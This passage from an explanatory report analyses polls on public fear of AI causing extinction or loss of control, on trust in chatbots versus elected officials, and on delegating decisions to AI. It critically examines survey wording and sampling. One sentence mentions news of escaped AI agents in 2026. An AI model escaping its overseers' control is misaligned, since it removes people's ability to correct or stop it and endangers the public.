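
AI could also gain influence without anyone seizing or granting power, if people stop deciding things for themselves. Many experts expect something like this. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports answers from 386 experts, collected for Elon University between December 2025 and February 2026. Eighty-two percent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. Fifty-six percent expected that AI would then "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activity and decisions.

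Influencing, guiding and controlling people involve very different amounts of power. A weather forecast influences when a farmer harvests, a navigation app guides a driver, and a prison guard controls a prisoner. An expert who expected AI only to influence or guide people in these ways could honestly have answered "nearly all", so the 56% doesn't measure how many experts expect AI to rule people. The experts were also not a random sample. Elon invited more than 4,000 people, fewer than one in ten took part, and those with strong views may have been the most willing.

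The American public appears to share the experts' concern about dependence, and the parties are less divided over it than over economic inequality. In the October poll reported by ABC News, 62% of adults saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, with a 13-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. Fewer adults, 54%, saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, and the gap between the parties was 30 points.

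The question about decisions concerned people in general, but in its June poll Fox asked voters about themselves. 79% said they control technology, while 20% said it controls them. The split was the same nearly 30 years earlier, before smartphones and social media.

Both polls could be right, because a person can feel in control today and still expect others to become dependent later. Fox's respondents would probably give the same answers if technology were steering them effectively, since someone whose news feed has gradually changed their opinions will usually think of those opinions as their own. Many of Elon's experts predicted that most people would accept AI's influence passively, and people who did so would have little reason to tell a pollster that technology controlled them.

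## How strong and how stable the fear of catastrophe is

Human extinction is the worst outcome that pollsters ask about, since people could lose control of AI, or live under its rule, and still survive. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told Yahoo and YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. A year later, 33% told ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos that there was a high risk of AI causing extinction. The two questions set very different thresholds, so the 20-point difference doesn't show that fear fell.

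### How many people expect extinction

Most of the 53% answered "somewhat likely", which a person could choose without considering the risk high. Headlines tend to omit this distinction. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) reported that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, although only a fifth called it very likely.

Two other polls from 2026 show how much the results depend on the answer options. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction. In a September poll for Politico, the British firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults to rate the risk on a scale. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant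 risk and 26% saw a moderate one.

| Poll of Americans | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
| Public First, September 2026 | Almost certain or a significant risk | 37% |
| ABC News, October 2026 | High risk | 33% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely | 27% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Very likely | 20% |
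| Public First, September 2026 | Almost certain | 17% |

The polls give fairly similar results on similar answers. The top two answers in Public First's poll add up to 37%, close to the 33% who saw a high risk in the ABC poll. In one poll 17% chose the most alarming answer available, and in another 20% did. Roughly a fifth of Americans choose the strongest answer, about a third see a serious danger, and more than half accept some real risk. The 33% is the most reliable of these figures because Ipsos used a probability sample.

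Americans are a little more likely than people in the other countries Public First polled to say AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language news report, says that 55% to 65% of people in the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain saw at least a moderate risk, and that an average of 12% across the six countries thought destruction was almost certain. In the United States the figure was 17%. If the 12% is a simple average, the figure for the other five countries was about 11%.

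Few poll questions set a deadline, and adding one lowers the figures sharply. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50 years. Nine percent thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The same 2,444 people answered both questions on the same scale, so the deadline is the most likely reason for the difference. In the same month, YouGov set no deadline and found that 44% thought extinction at least somewhat likely. Part of that further increase may come from the wording of the answers, since "somewhat likely" is weaker than "moderately likely".

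### Has the fear grown?

YouGov's 44% from April 2023 and the 53% from October 2025 look like evidence of growing fear. Both polls used YouGov's panel, set no deadline and counted people who answered "very likely" or "somewhat likely". However, the 2025 question had no "not sure" option. In the 2023 poll, 16% to 19% were unsure how likely humanity was to end from any cause. If about 17% were also unsure about AI, the share among those with an opinion would be:

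44 / (100 − 17) ≈ 53%

So the missing option alone could explain the whole increase.

YouGov has also repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". These results are easier to compare.

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

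The second figure comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), the third from MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, and the last two from YouGov (2025). Concern fell by about ten points between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024, too large a drop to be due to chance. The first poll came shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", so concern may have declined as the news coverage faded. AI became much more capable over the same period. By June 2025 concern had returned to its late 2023 level.

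Since then, liberals have become much more worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Unless moderates became less worried, concern among the whole public must have risen too.

Party loyalty probably contributed to the rise in worry, since conservatives could follow the same news about the escaped agents and the warnings of 2026 but did not become more worried. It may also influence general opinion of AI. The ABC poll found a similar divide, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction. But The Blaze reports that in Public First's poll, 17% of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The most convinced people may therefore be less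 partisan than those who are merely worried.

September 2026 was an unusually strong test of whether news changes opinion of AI. An Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of extinction, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, in which 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. In the same poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. With 1,277 respondents, a three-point rise could easily be chance. General opinion of AI barely moved in a month when most people had heard the warnings, though the poll doesn't show whether fear of extinction changed.

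### How AI ranks among the ways the world could end

Before chatbots were common, some Americans already expected AI to be catastrophic. For a 2019 report, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 adults about how humanity would be affected by machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than the typical person. Twelve percent thought the effect would be extremely bad, possibly leading to extinction, and another 22% thought it would be bad on balance. About a quarter expected it to be good.

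Those respondents judged AI by itself. When pollsters ask about AI alongside other threats, its rank depends on whether people rate each threat or must choose among them. YouGov asked people to rate nine possible causes of extinction in April 2023, and in August 2025 it asked people to choose up to three likely causes. Rethink Priorities let people choose only one.

| Cause of extinction | Concerned, 2023 | Among up to three picks, 2025 | Single likeliest, 2023 |
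|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or war | 66% | 55% | 42% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% | 8% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% | – |
| AI | 46% | 16% | 4% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% | – |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% | – |

The share for AI falls from 46% in the table's first poll to 4% in its last, although both polls took place in the same month. Neither figure is wrong, because a person who thinks nuclear war has a 20% chance of ending humanity and AI a 15% chance would be counted in the 46% but not in the 4%.

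Nuclear war leads on every measure and keeps most of its share when people have to choose. AI loses about two-thirds of its share between the first column and the second, and drops below asteroids. Alien invasion falls to almost nothing. In the 2023 poll, 25% of Americans also said an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. That figure is a useful guide to how readily people accept an alarming suggestion. The figure for AI on the same question was 44%, which is well above 25%, but by only 19 points.

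The difference between the parties also reverses when people have to choose among causes. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked robots or AI. These shares depend partly on what else people fear. Fifty-six percent of Democrats used one of their three picks on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Democrats had fewer picks left and weren't necessarily less worried about AI. Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in 2023, when 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI as the most likely cause.

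### Why few voters call AI a top issue

Voters who think AI could kill everyone don't necessarily treat it as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both.

Among voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction, 2 in 27 named AI as a top issue, or about 7%. Among everyone else, 4 in 73 did, or about 5%. Rounding makes both figures rough, but voters who expected extinction seem to have been hardly any more likely than others to treat AI as a priority.

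The magazine's headline claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong. Voters who could pick only two issues may have picked the cost of groceries and health care and still care about a third. The poll also ended on June 3, before the summer's incidents, so AI may now rank higher.

Less drastic harms worry more people. In the October ABC poll, about twice as many people saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs as saw a high risk of extinction. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI, 72% said a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. People who worried more were more likely to expect AI to do more harm than good. Worry was less closely linked to expecting extinction. The researchers suggested that job losses may be easier to imagine than extinction and easier to do something about.

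Lakshya Jain, director of political data at The Argument, expects AI to stay a low priority until people see its effects in their own lives, and then to rise quickly. He compares this to the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. Polls had shown that the idea was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. It is uncertain whether fear of extinction would follow the same pattern, because nobody would be alive to react afterward. The closest equivalent would be a serious accident that people took as a warning.

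### What changes people's minds

A persuasive talk can change the views of some listeners within an hour. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

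Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unhindered. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this exaggerates the change because each range is 20 points wide. Sixty-one percent of people gave the same answer both times, 33% gave a higher one and 7% gave a lower one.

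| How much people already knew | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their minds most, which suggests that fear of extinction is unsettled among people who have heard few arguments about it. They also became more confident in their estimates, although most of the arguments had been new to them an hour earlier. The decline among the experts came from two people.

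The study provides little evidence about the public's views. People who go to hear about a book with that title are unusual, and their average estimate was already about 50% when they arrived. The researchers had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted until the next week.

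The style of a text seems to matter less than its content. Critics often complain that writers make AI frightening by describing it as if it were a person. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either chatbot technology or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Each set came in two versions, only one of which described AI as if it were a person. For example, that version said nobody fully understands how AI models "think", while the other said nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

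The researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 participants. They compared how answers changed on 13 measures, including whether humans would lose control of AI. With both technologies combined, the evidence favored little or no difference between the two versions on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For chatbots alone, the evidence on losing control was also inconclusive.

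A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of AI disasters, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward they saw AI's effect on society as more negative and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, were about 147,000 for views of AI's effect on society and 37 for confidence in testing. These factors measure how strong the evidence is that answers changed, and even a very large one can come from a fairly small change.

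People who read warnings about catastrophe became clearly gloomier about AI in general, but the warnings had no clear effect on whether they expected humans to lose control of it. The test may have missed an effect because the researchers used different statements about control before and after the reading. They also didn't ask about extinction.

Some critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. In experiments published in 2025, Hoes and Gilardi tested this by showing people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. However, the experiments measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines. Talk of extinction could still take attention away from other problems in newspapers and parliaments, which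 have limited time.

### What AI researchers worry about

Few AI researchers mention extinction when asked what worries them most about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey from the summer of 2024. The team invited almost 100,000 researchers who had published papers on AI and analyzed 4,260 responses. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", other misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and jobs in 7.1%. Existential risk, which includes extinction, came up in 3.4%.

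That low figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for keeping AI aligned with human values and under control (4.0%), for superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%) and for humans losing their power to act (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, though the true total may be lower because one answer could fall into several categories. Even on this broader count, about nine in ten researchers were most worried about something else.

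Researchers sound far more alarmed when asked for a probability. In a 2023 survey, they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The question was worded almost the same as the one Kestin and Soares later used at Harvard. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the group behind the survey focuses on existential risk, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are. But the two results are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of disaster and still worry more about fake news, which is already here.

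Like researchers, many members of the public think AI poses some risk of extinction, but few rank it as their top concern. Ranking it below other concerns is not enough to show that the public's fear is ignorant or insincere, unless it also shows this about researchers.

Researchers and the British public also broadly agree about the main harms. When the London team gave researchers a list of possible harms from a 2023 survey of the British public, both groups' top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagree much more about benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the public did. These comparisons are rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, although those working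 in Britain gave similar answers to the rest.

Pew's paired surveys, published in April 2025, found a similar pattern in the United States. Of 1,013 AI experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet 56% of experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Brauner and colleagues, however, found that German respondents were more pessimistic than researchers about the chance of losing control of AI.

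### Is the fear shallow, or do nearer problems crowd it out?

One explanation for these results is that pollsters create much of the fear by asking about it. The best evidence comes from YouGov's second poll of April 2023. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then named causes, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. Anyone worried about nuclear weapons ending the human race should also be worried about the human race ending, so at least 23% of respondents expressed a worry they hadn't expressed a few minutes earlier.

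In a later YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. YouGov's June 2025 figure for AI alone was slightly higher, even though AI is only one such technology. A quarter of Americans also called an alien invasion likely. These results suggest that answers to such questions may not be firm estimates of risk.

Other evidence suggests that the fear is real. YouGov's first poll in April 2023 mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about AI. The second poll removed that warning, and 46% were still concerned. In Rethink Priorities' survey, people who thought extinction more likely were also more likely to support a pause in AI research, which would be unlikely if they had answered at random.

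The fear also varies with people's experience of AI. In the second YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so frequent users weren't simply more anxious about everything. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and over to be concerned about AI (60% and 30%), but the gap was about as large for alien invasions, so age is less informative.

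If nearer problems crowd out a real fear of AI, people who think extinction likely should still give AI more priority than people who don't. The Argument's figures show almost no difference, which counts against this explanation. But a question about people's top two issues can miss a real fear, because even frightened people have more immediate concerns, such as paying rent. Nuclear war leads every list of extinction threats but doesn't dominate most elections, and few people would conclude that nobody really fears it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't settle the matter either, because they tested whether talk of extinction displaces concern about present harms, not whether present concerns displace fear of extinction.

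Each explanation probably fits different people. The roughly one-fifth who choose the most alarming answers are the most likely to have a real fear but consider other problems more important. Many of those who answer "somewhat likely" or "somewhat concerned" may have formed their opinion when they read the question. National totals can't show how many people belong to each group, because a total can stay at 43% while thousands of people change their answers in both directions. Asking the same people again several months later would show whether those who were afraid still are.

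## Whether people trust AI more than their leaders

People can fear what AI may become and still trust the chatbot on their phone, perhaps more than they trust their leaders. The best-known evidence comes from the Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in the fourth round, in May 2025, 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28% for elected officials.

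### What trusting AI can mean

Ruth, the bookkeeper, thinks her mayor means well but is hopeless with money. She trusts her chatbot to add up figures, checks anything it tells her about tax law, and doesn't trust the company that sells it. Her answer to a pollster might depend on whether the question is about AI acting in her interest, making good decisions, or giving accurate information, and on whether it refers to the chatbot or the company.

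Survey answers on this question depend on the wording. Participants in the Global Dialogues were about twice as likely to trust chatbots as elected officials to act in their interest, but fewer than four in ten thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives. They trusted AI companies about as little as they trusted politicians. People in the United States doubt the accuracy of AI's information about as much as the government's.

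### Who takes part in the Global Dialogues

The survey company Prolific recruits about 1,000 people online for each round. Its case study *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) describes the method. Each region of the world gets places in proportion to its population. Prolific also balances the sample by sex and country in regions where it has many members. In regions where it has few, anyone can join until the places run out.

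Participants join an online session of about half an hour in one of seven languages. They answer set questions, write comments and vote on other people's comments. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* page, outside organizations, including AI companies, can submit questions.

The project has described its participants as a representative sample of the globe. But in its account of the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project says that the survey is not a nationally representative poll and that its participants are mostly young, urban and comfortable online. Sixty-seven percent were under 35.

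Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured how far the samples differ from the world's population. (Hadfield works for the project.) The score is

1 − ½ Σ|*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

where *pᵢ* is a group's share of the sample and *qᵢ* is its share of the population. If 45% of the world lived in the countryside but only 15% of the sample did, the score would be 1 − ½(0.30 + 0.30) = 0.70. When Hadfield divided people by country, sex and age together, seven rounds scored 0.34 on average, which his own scale classes as poor. Even a perfectly chosen sample of 1,000 could score only 0.79, because there are 2,699 such groups.

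The World Values Survey, a much larger academic project, scored even lower, at 0.20, because it covered fewer countries. But Hadfield estimates that, after weighting, a round of the World Values Survey is as precise as a random sample of about 5,700 people, while a round of the Global Dialogues is as precise as one of about 189. That would give the Global Dialogues a margin of error of roughly 7 points, even if participants were otherwise typical of their age, sex and country.

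Participants in the Global Dialogues probably used AI more than most people do. Banks reports that about half used it daily by choice and that 71% felt it had already improved their lives. In the United States, where chatbots are easy to get, AP-NORC (2026) found that 11% of adults used them daily. The two figures for daily use don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the Global Dialogues include too many keen users.

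Having too many daily AI users in a sample could greatly overstate the public's trust in AI. Suppose that 75% of daily users trust their chatbot and 40% of everyone else does (both rates are invented). A sample in which half the people are daily users would put trust at about 58%, but if only 15% of the population used AI daily, the true figure would be about 45%. Quotas for region, sex and country would not correct this kind of error.

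### How chatbots compare with doctors, companies and politicians

Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, has published levels of trust and distrust for several groups. The only figure for doctors is secondhand, from *Computer says yes* (Gunz, 2026), a fund manager's commentary.

| Who or what | Trust | Distrust | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors | 87% | – | Gunz |
| AI chatbots | 57% | 16% | Agnew |
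| Faith and community leaders | 44% | 29% | Agnew; distrust calculated from the project's figures |
| Large corporations | 36% | – | Gunz |
| AI companies | 35% | 37% | Agnew |
| Elected representatives | 28–33% | – | Tech and Social Cohesion; Gunz |

*How the World Lives with AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's report on the 2025 rounds, ranks chatbots above civil servants and below public research institutions in trust. Trust in civil servants must therefore have been below roughly 57%.

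The 58% figure for chatbots is the highest of several published. The report on 2025 gives 55%, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives 50% for three rounds combined. Even at 50%, chatbots would be well ahead of elected representatives.

By Agnew's figures, at least 22% of participants trusted chatbots but not the companies that make them. Part of that gap may come from the wording of the questions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that participants rated chatbots on acting in their "best interests" but AI companies on doing "what is right". The standard for companies may be harder to meet, because a company could serve its customers well and still treat its workers or competitors badly.

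Many Americans are suspicious of the organizations developing AI. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, only 5% believed that the organizations leading AI's development represented their interests, and 47% said they did not, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

### Three versions of the 58%

Two Collective Intelligence Project publications describe the 58% as something other than the share who trusted their chatbot. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* calls it the share who trust chatbots *more than* their elected representatives. *Democracy and AI*, a review from the same year, calls it the share who agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives.

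The last version is almost certainly a mistake. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that 38% agreed with the statement about better decisions in the fourth round, when 58% trusted their chatbot. The project's own report on 2025 gives 37%, and the figure in the ninth round was 36.6%.

It is also unlikely that 58% agreed in another round. The project combined rounds three, four and six, with 3,076 participants, and found that 38% agreed. If 58% had agreed in either round three or round six, fewer than 20% would have agreed in the other, but the project reported that agreement rose only slightly from one round to the next.

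The mix-up may have come from the project's snapshot, which reports answers to the question about better decisions under a heading about people trusting chatbots more than their representatives. Someone who later went back for the number could easily have attached the trust figure to the wrong question.

### How many trust the chatbot more?

The version in the index, that 58% trust chatbots more than representatives, is harder to judge, because it depends on how many people trusted both. If trust is scored as yes or no, these are the two extremes:

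| Participants who trust… | Everyone who trusts officials also trusts the chatbot | Nobody trusts both |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot only | 30% | 58% |
| Both | 28% | 0% |
| Officials only | 0% | 28% |
| Neither | 42% | 14% |

So between 30% and 58% trusted their chatbot but not elected officials. If the two kinds of trust were unrelated, the share would be 0.58 × 0.72, or about 42%. It could be 58% only if nobody trusted both, which is very unlikely because some people are more trusting than others.

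However, a person who trusts both may still trust the chatbot more. By Agnew's figures, about 28% of participants neither trusted nor distrusted chatbots, and any of them who distrusted politicians also trusted chatbots more. The share who trust chatbots more than politicians could therefore be above or below 58%. Researchers would have to compare each participant's two ratings to find it. The two totals show only that it is at least 30%.

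### Whether people believe what AI tells them

AI has no clear lead over government when the question is about accuracy. AP-NORC surveyed a probability sample of 1,036 American adults in July and August 2026. Forty-four percent had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Forty-nine percent were not very or not at all confident that information from chatbots and AI search results was reliable and factual, so at most 51% were more confident than that. The two questions used different answer scales, so the small difference between 44% and 51% doesn't show that Americans believe AI more.

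Quinnipiac asked a stricter question and found much less trust. Only 21% of respondents trusted AI's information most of the time or almost always, while 76% trusted it only sometimes or hardly ever. These shares had barely changed since April 2025, although the share using AI for research had risen from 37% to 51%. People evidently use chatbots without fully believing them, so increased use is poor evidence that trust has grown.

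Trust in government information also changes with the party in power. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in federal agencies' information rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. A Democrat whose opinion of chatbots never changed might have trusted the government more than AI in 2024 but less in 2026. Any poll that compares trust in AI with trust in a country's leaders will therefore partly reflect which party is in power.

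### High trust in AI or low trust in politicians?

In the Global Dialogues, the gap between trust in AI chatbots and trust in elected officials seems to reflect both high trust in chatbots and low trust in officials. Trust in faith and community leaders, at 44%, is near the middle of the list. In round four, chatbots were 14 points above that level and elected officials were 16 points below it, so the two contributed about equally to the gap. This split is only a rough guide, because a different midpoint would change it.

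Polls in the United States often find low trust in politicians but seldom find high trust in AI. YouGov asked 2,177 American citizens in February and March 2026 whom they trusted to use technology responsibly. Politicians came last of 14 options, with 22%, while 74% trusted health care providers. The word "politicians" may have lowered the result, since 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly. *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026) cites a poll by the Partnership for Public Service in which 27% of Americans trusted the federal government, down from 33% in an earlier poll.

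YouGov's 22% isn't directly comparable with the 58% who trusted their chatbot, because using technology responsibly differs from acting in someone's interest. An NBC News poll offers a better comparison, because NBC asked registered voters about their feelings toward AI and politicians in the same way. According to the Blaze Media opinion column *AI's PR is in the toilet*, 26% felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative. This was a worse balance than for any politician in the poll, and only the Democratic Party and Iran ranked lower.

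Americans rated AI below politicians, while participants in the Global Dialogues rated chatbots far above them. The samples differed, and so did what people were judging. The term "artificial intelligence" can bring to mind layoffs, data centers and billionaires, whereas "your chatbot" refers to a product that someone has chosen and may use every day.

Project Liberty's newsletter *Who do you trust more* (2025) calls the comparison between chatbots and elected officials "apples-to-oranges" because chatbots have become companions, therapists and cheerleaders. Chatbots also have an easier task, because they can help one user without taking anything from another, while a politician who builds a road has to tax people and put the road near somebody's house. People who dislike their chatbot can also switch to a different one, but many voters are represented by someone they voted against.

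In January 2019, Spain's IE University polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries, and a quarter said they would prefer AI to politicians for making policy decisions (World Economic Forum, 2019). ChatGPT was released almost four years later, so few respondents can have had a helpful AI adviser in mind. Some may have chosen AI mainly because they disliked politicians.

People may also trust chatbots because chatbots answer every message, even though they can't change laws. In surveys by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, 68% of people said that voting influences what governments do, but only 31% thought it likely that the political system lets people like them have a say. Tech and Social Cohesion quotes a 2024 OECD finding that 69% of people who felt they had a voice in government had high or moderately high trust in it, compared with 22% of those who felt they had no voice.

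### Which countries differ

The Global Dialogues can't show which countries trust chatbots more than politicians. With about 1,000 participants in nearly 70 countries, the average country has about 15, and even a random sample of 15 people has a margin of error of 25 points. Results for small regions are hardly more reliable. The project reports that agreement with one item about AI's effect on personal relationships ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. Central Asia has about 1% of the world's population, so its 13% may represent one or two people.

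Surveys with large national samples are better for comparing countries. Pew loses points on the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Representativeness Index* for interviewing about 1,000 people in every country, whether it is as large as India or as small as Singapore. Pew's combined sample therefore represents the world's population poorly, but its national samples are large enough for researchers to compare the two countries.

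The best international evidence on trust in AI itself is the University of Melbourne's online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, described in Melbourne Business School's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). The school's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that more than half were unwilling to trust AI, but that people in emerging economies were much more willing than those in advanced ones. Most of the world's people live in emerging economies, so a sample that matches the world's population should show more trust than an American one. This may help explain why the Global Dialogues and American polls differ so much.

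People in emerging economies don't necessarily turn to AI because their politicians have failed them. Biały and colleagues describe a 2024 study in Thailand in which trust in the government's use of AI depended largely on trust in the government. If people saw AI mainly as an escape from bad government, those who trusted the government less should have trusted its use of AI more. But this finding concerns the government's use of AI, and a person could easily distrust that and still rely on a private chatbot.

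### Does trusting a chatbot mean accepting rule by AI?

At least some people may well trust AI more than their leaders. Participants rated chatbots highly on acting in their interests, which many voters think politicians fail to do. More than a third also said AI could make better decisions than their representatives, and that share was almost the same in 2026 as in 2025, so it isn't a passing reaction to one news story. Frustration with politics could make AI decision-making more attractive. In the ninth round, 48.7% said one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything. Governments may also give AI a political role before voters ask them to. Project Liberty notes that Albania has already appointed a chatbot, Diella, as a minister.

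Trust in chatbots does not show that people are ready to be governed by AI. Eighty-seven percent of participants trusted family doctors, far more than trusted chatbots, yet nobody takes this as support for government by doctors. People can trust an adviser because they remain free to ignore the advice. If the adviser could set their taxes, they would want to know who had appointed it and how to remove it.

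The participants' other answers support this conclusion. In round four, at least 20% trusted their chatbot to act in their interests but did not agree that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. Even agreement is weak evidence that people trust AI more than their leaders, because the statement is only that AI *could* decide better, the comparison is with unpopular politicians, and some people agree with almost any statement. In round nine, only 3.7% chose having an AI decide on their behalf as their preferred way to handle community decisions. So at least about nine in ten of those who said AI could decide better did not choose that option.

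Trust in an AI's maker would also matter more if the AI had real power. A company or government would have to build and run any AI that governed people, and only about a third of participants trusted AI companies. Someone who is happy to take a chatbot's advice on a letter to their landlord may not want the company that made it to run the housing department.

Americans' use of chatbots also suggests that they are cautious about giving AI political influence. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that in October, 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections, although about half of adults use chatbots. Forty percent of that 8%, or roughly 3% of all adults, asked for suggestions about how to vote.

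The results are therefore weak evidence that people would accept an AI ruler, and the openness they show is largely hypothetical. They are better evidence that chatbots could influence people, because an adviser who seems to be on someone's side can change their mind without holding office. Few Americans sought such advice from chatbots in 2026, but 11% of those under 50 were using them for election information, compared with 4% of older adults.

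## Which decisions people would let AI make

People who trust a chatbot's advice may still not want it to decide for them. People can delegate part of a decision and leave the rest to a human. Polls in the United States and Britain find much less support for AI that takes actions than for AI that provides information.

### Four degrees of delegation

Suppose Ruth, the bookkeeper, applies for a loan again. Her bank could use AI in four ways.

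| Degree of delegation | What happens to Ruth's application | Who can stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| AI informs | AI summarizes her accounts, and an employee decides | The employee |
| AI recommends | AI advises refusing her, and an employee decides | The employee, if he questions the advice |
| AI decides, but a human can overrule it | AI refuses her, and she can appeal to an employee | The employee, if she appeals |
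| AI decides alone | AI refuses her, and the refusal is final | Nobody |

People can reasonably trust the same AI with one of these roles but not another. Suppose it is wrong about five applications in 100, and an employee who reads its advice catches four of those mistakes without adding any of his own. The bank then makes one mistake per 100 applications if the AI only recommends, and five if it decides alone.

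Deciding also takes more than accuracy. Someone has to judge whether an illness excuses a missed payment and how much risk the bank should take. Ruth may also want a person to answer for the result.

In December 2025, YouGov asked Americans about trust in AI that informs and, in a separate survey four days later, about AI that makes decisions or takes actions. Thirty-one percent trusted AI at least somewhat to provide information or recommendations, and 41% distrusted it. For decisions and actions, 18% trusted it and 53% did not. In Britain, YouGov found that trust fell from 28% to 14%. (The British article's list of key findings gives 18%, which is the American figure and probably a copying mistake.)

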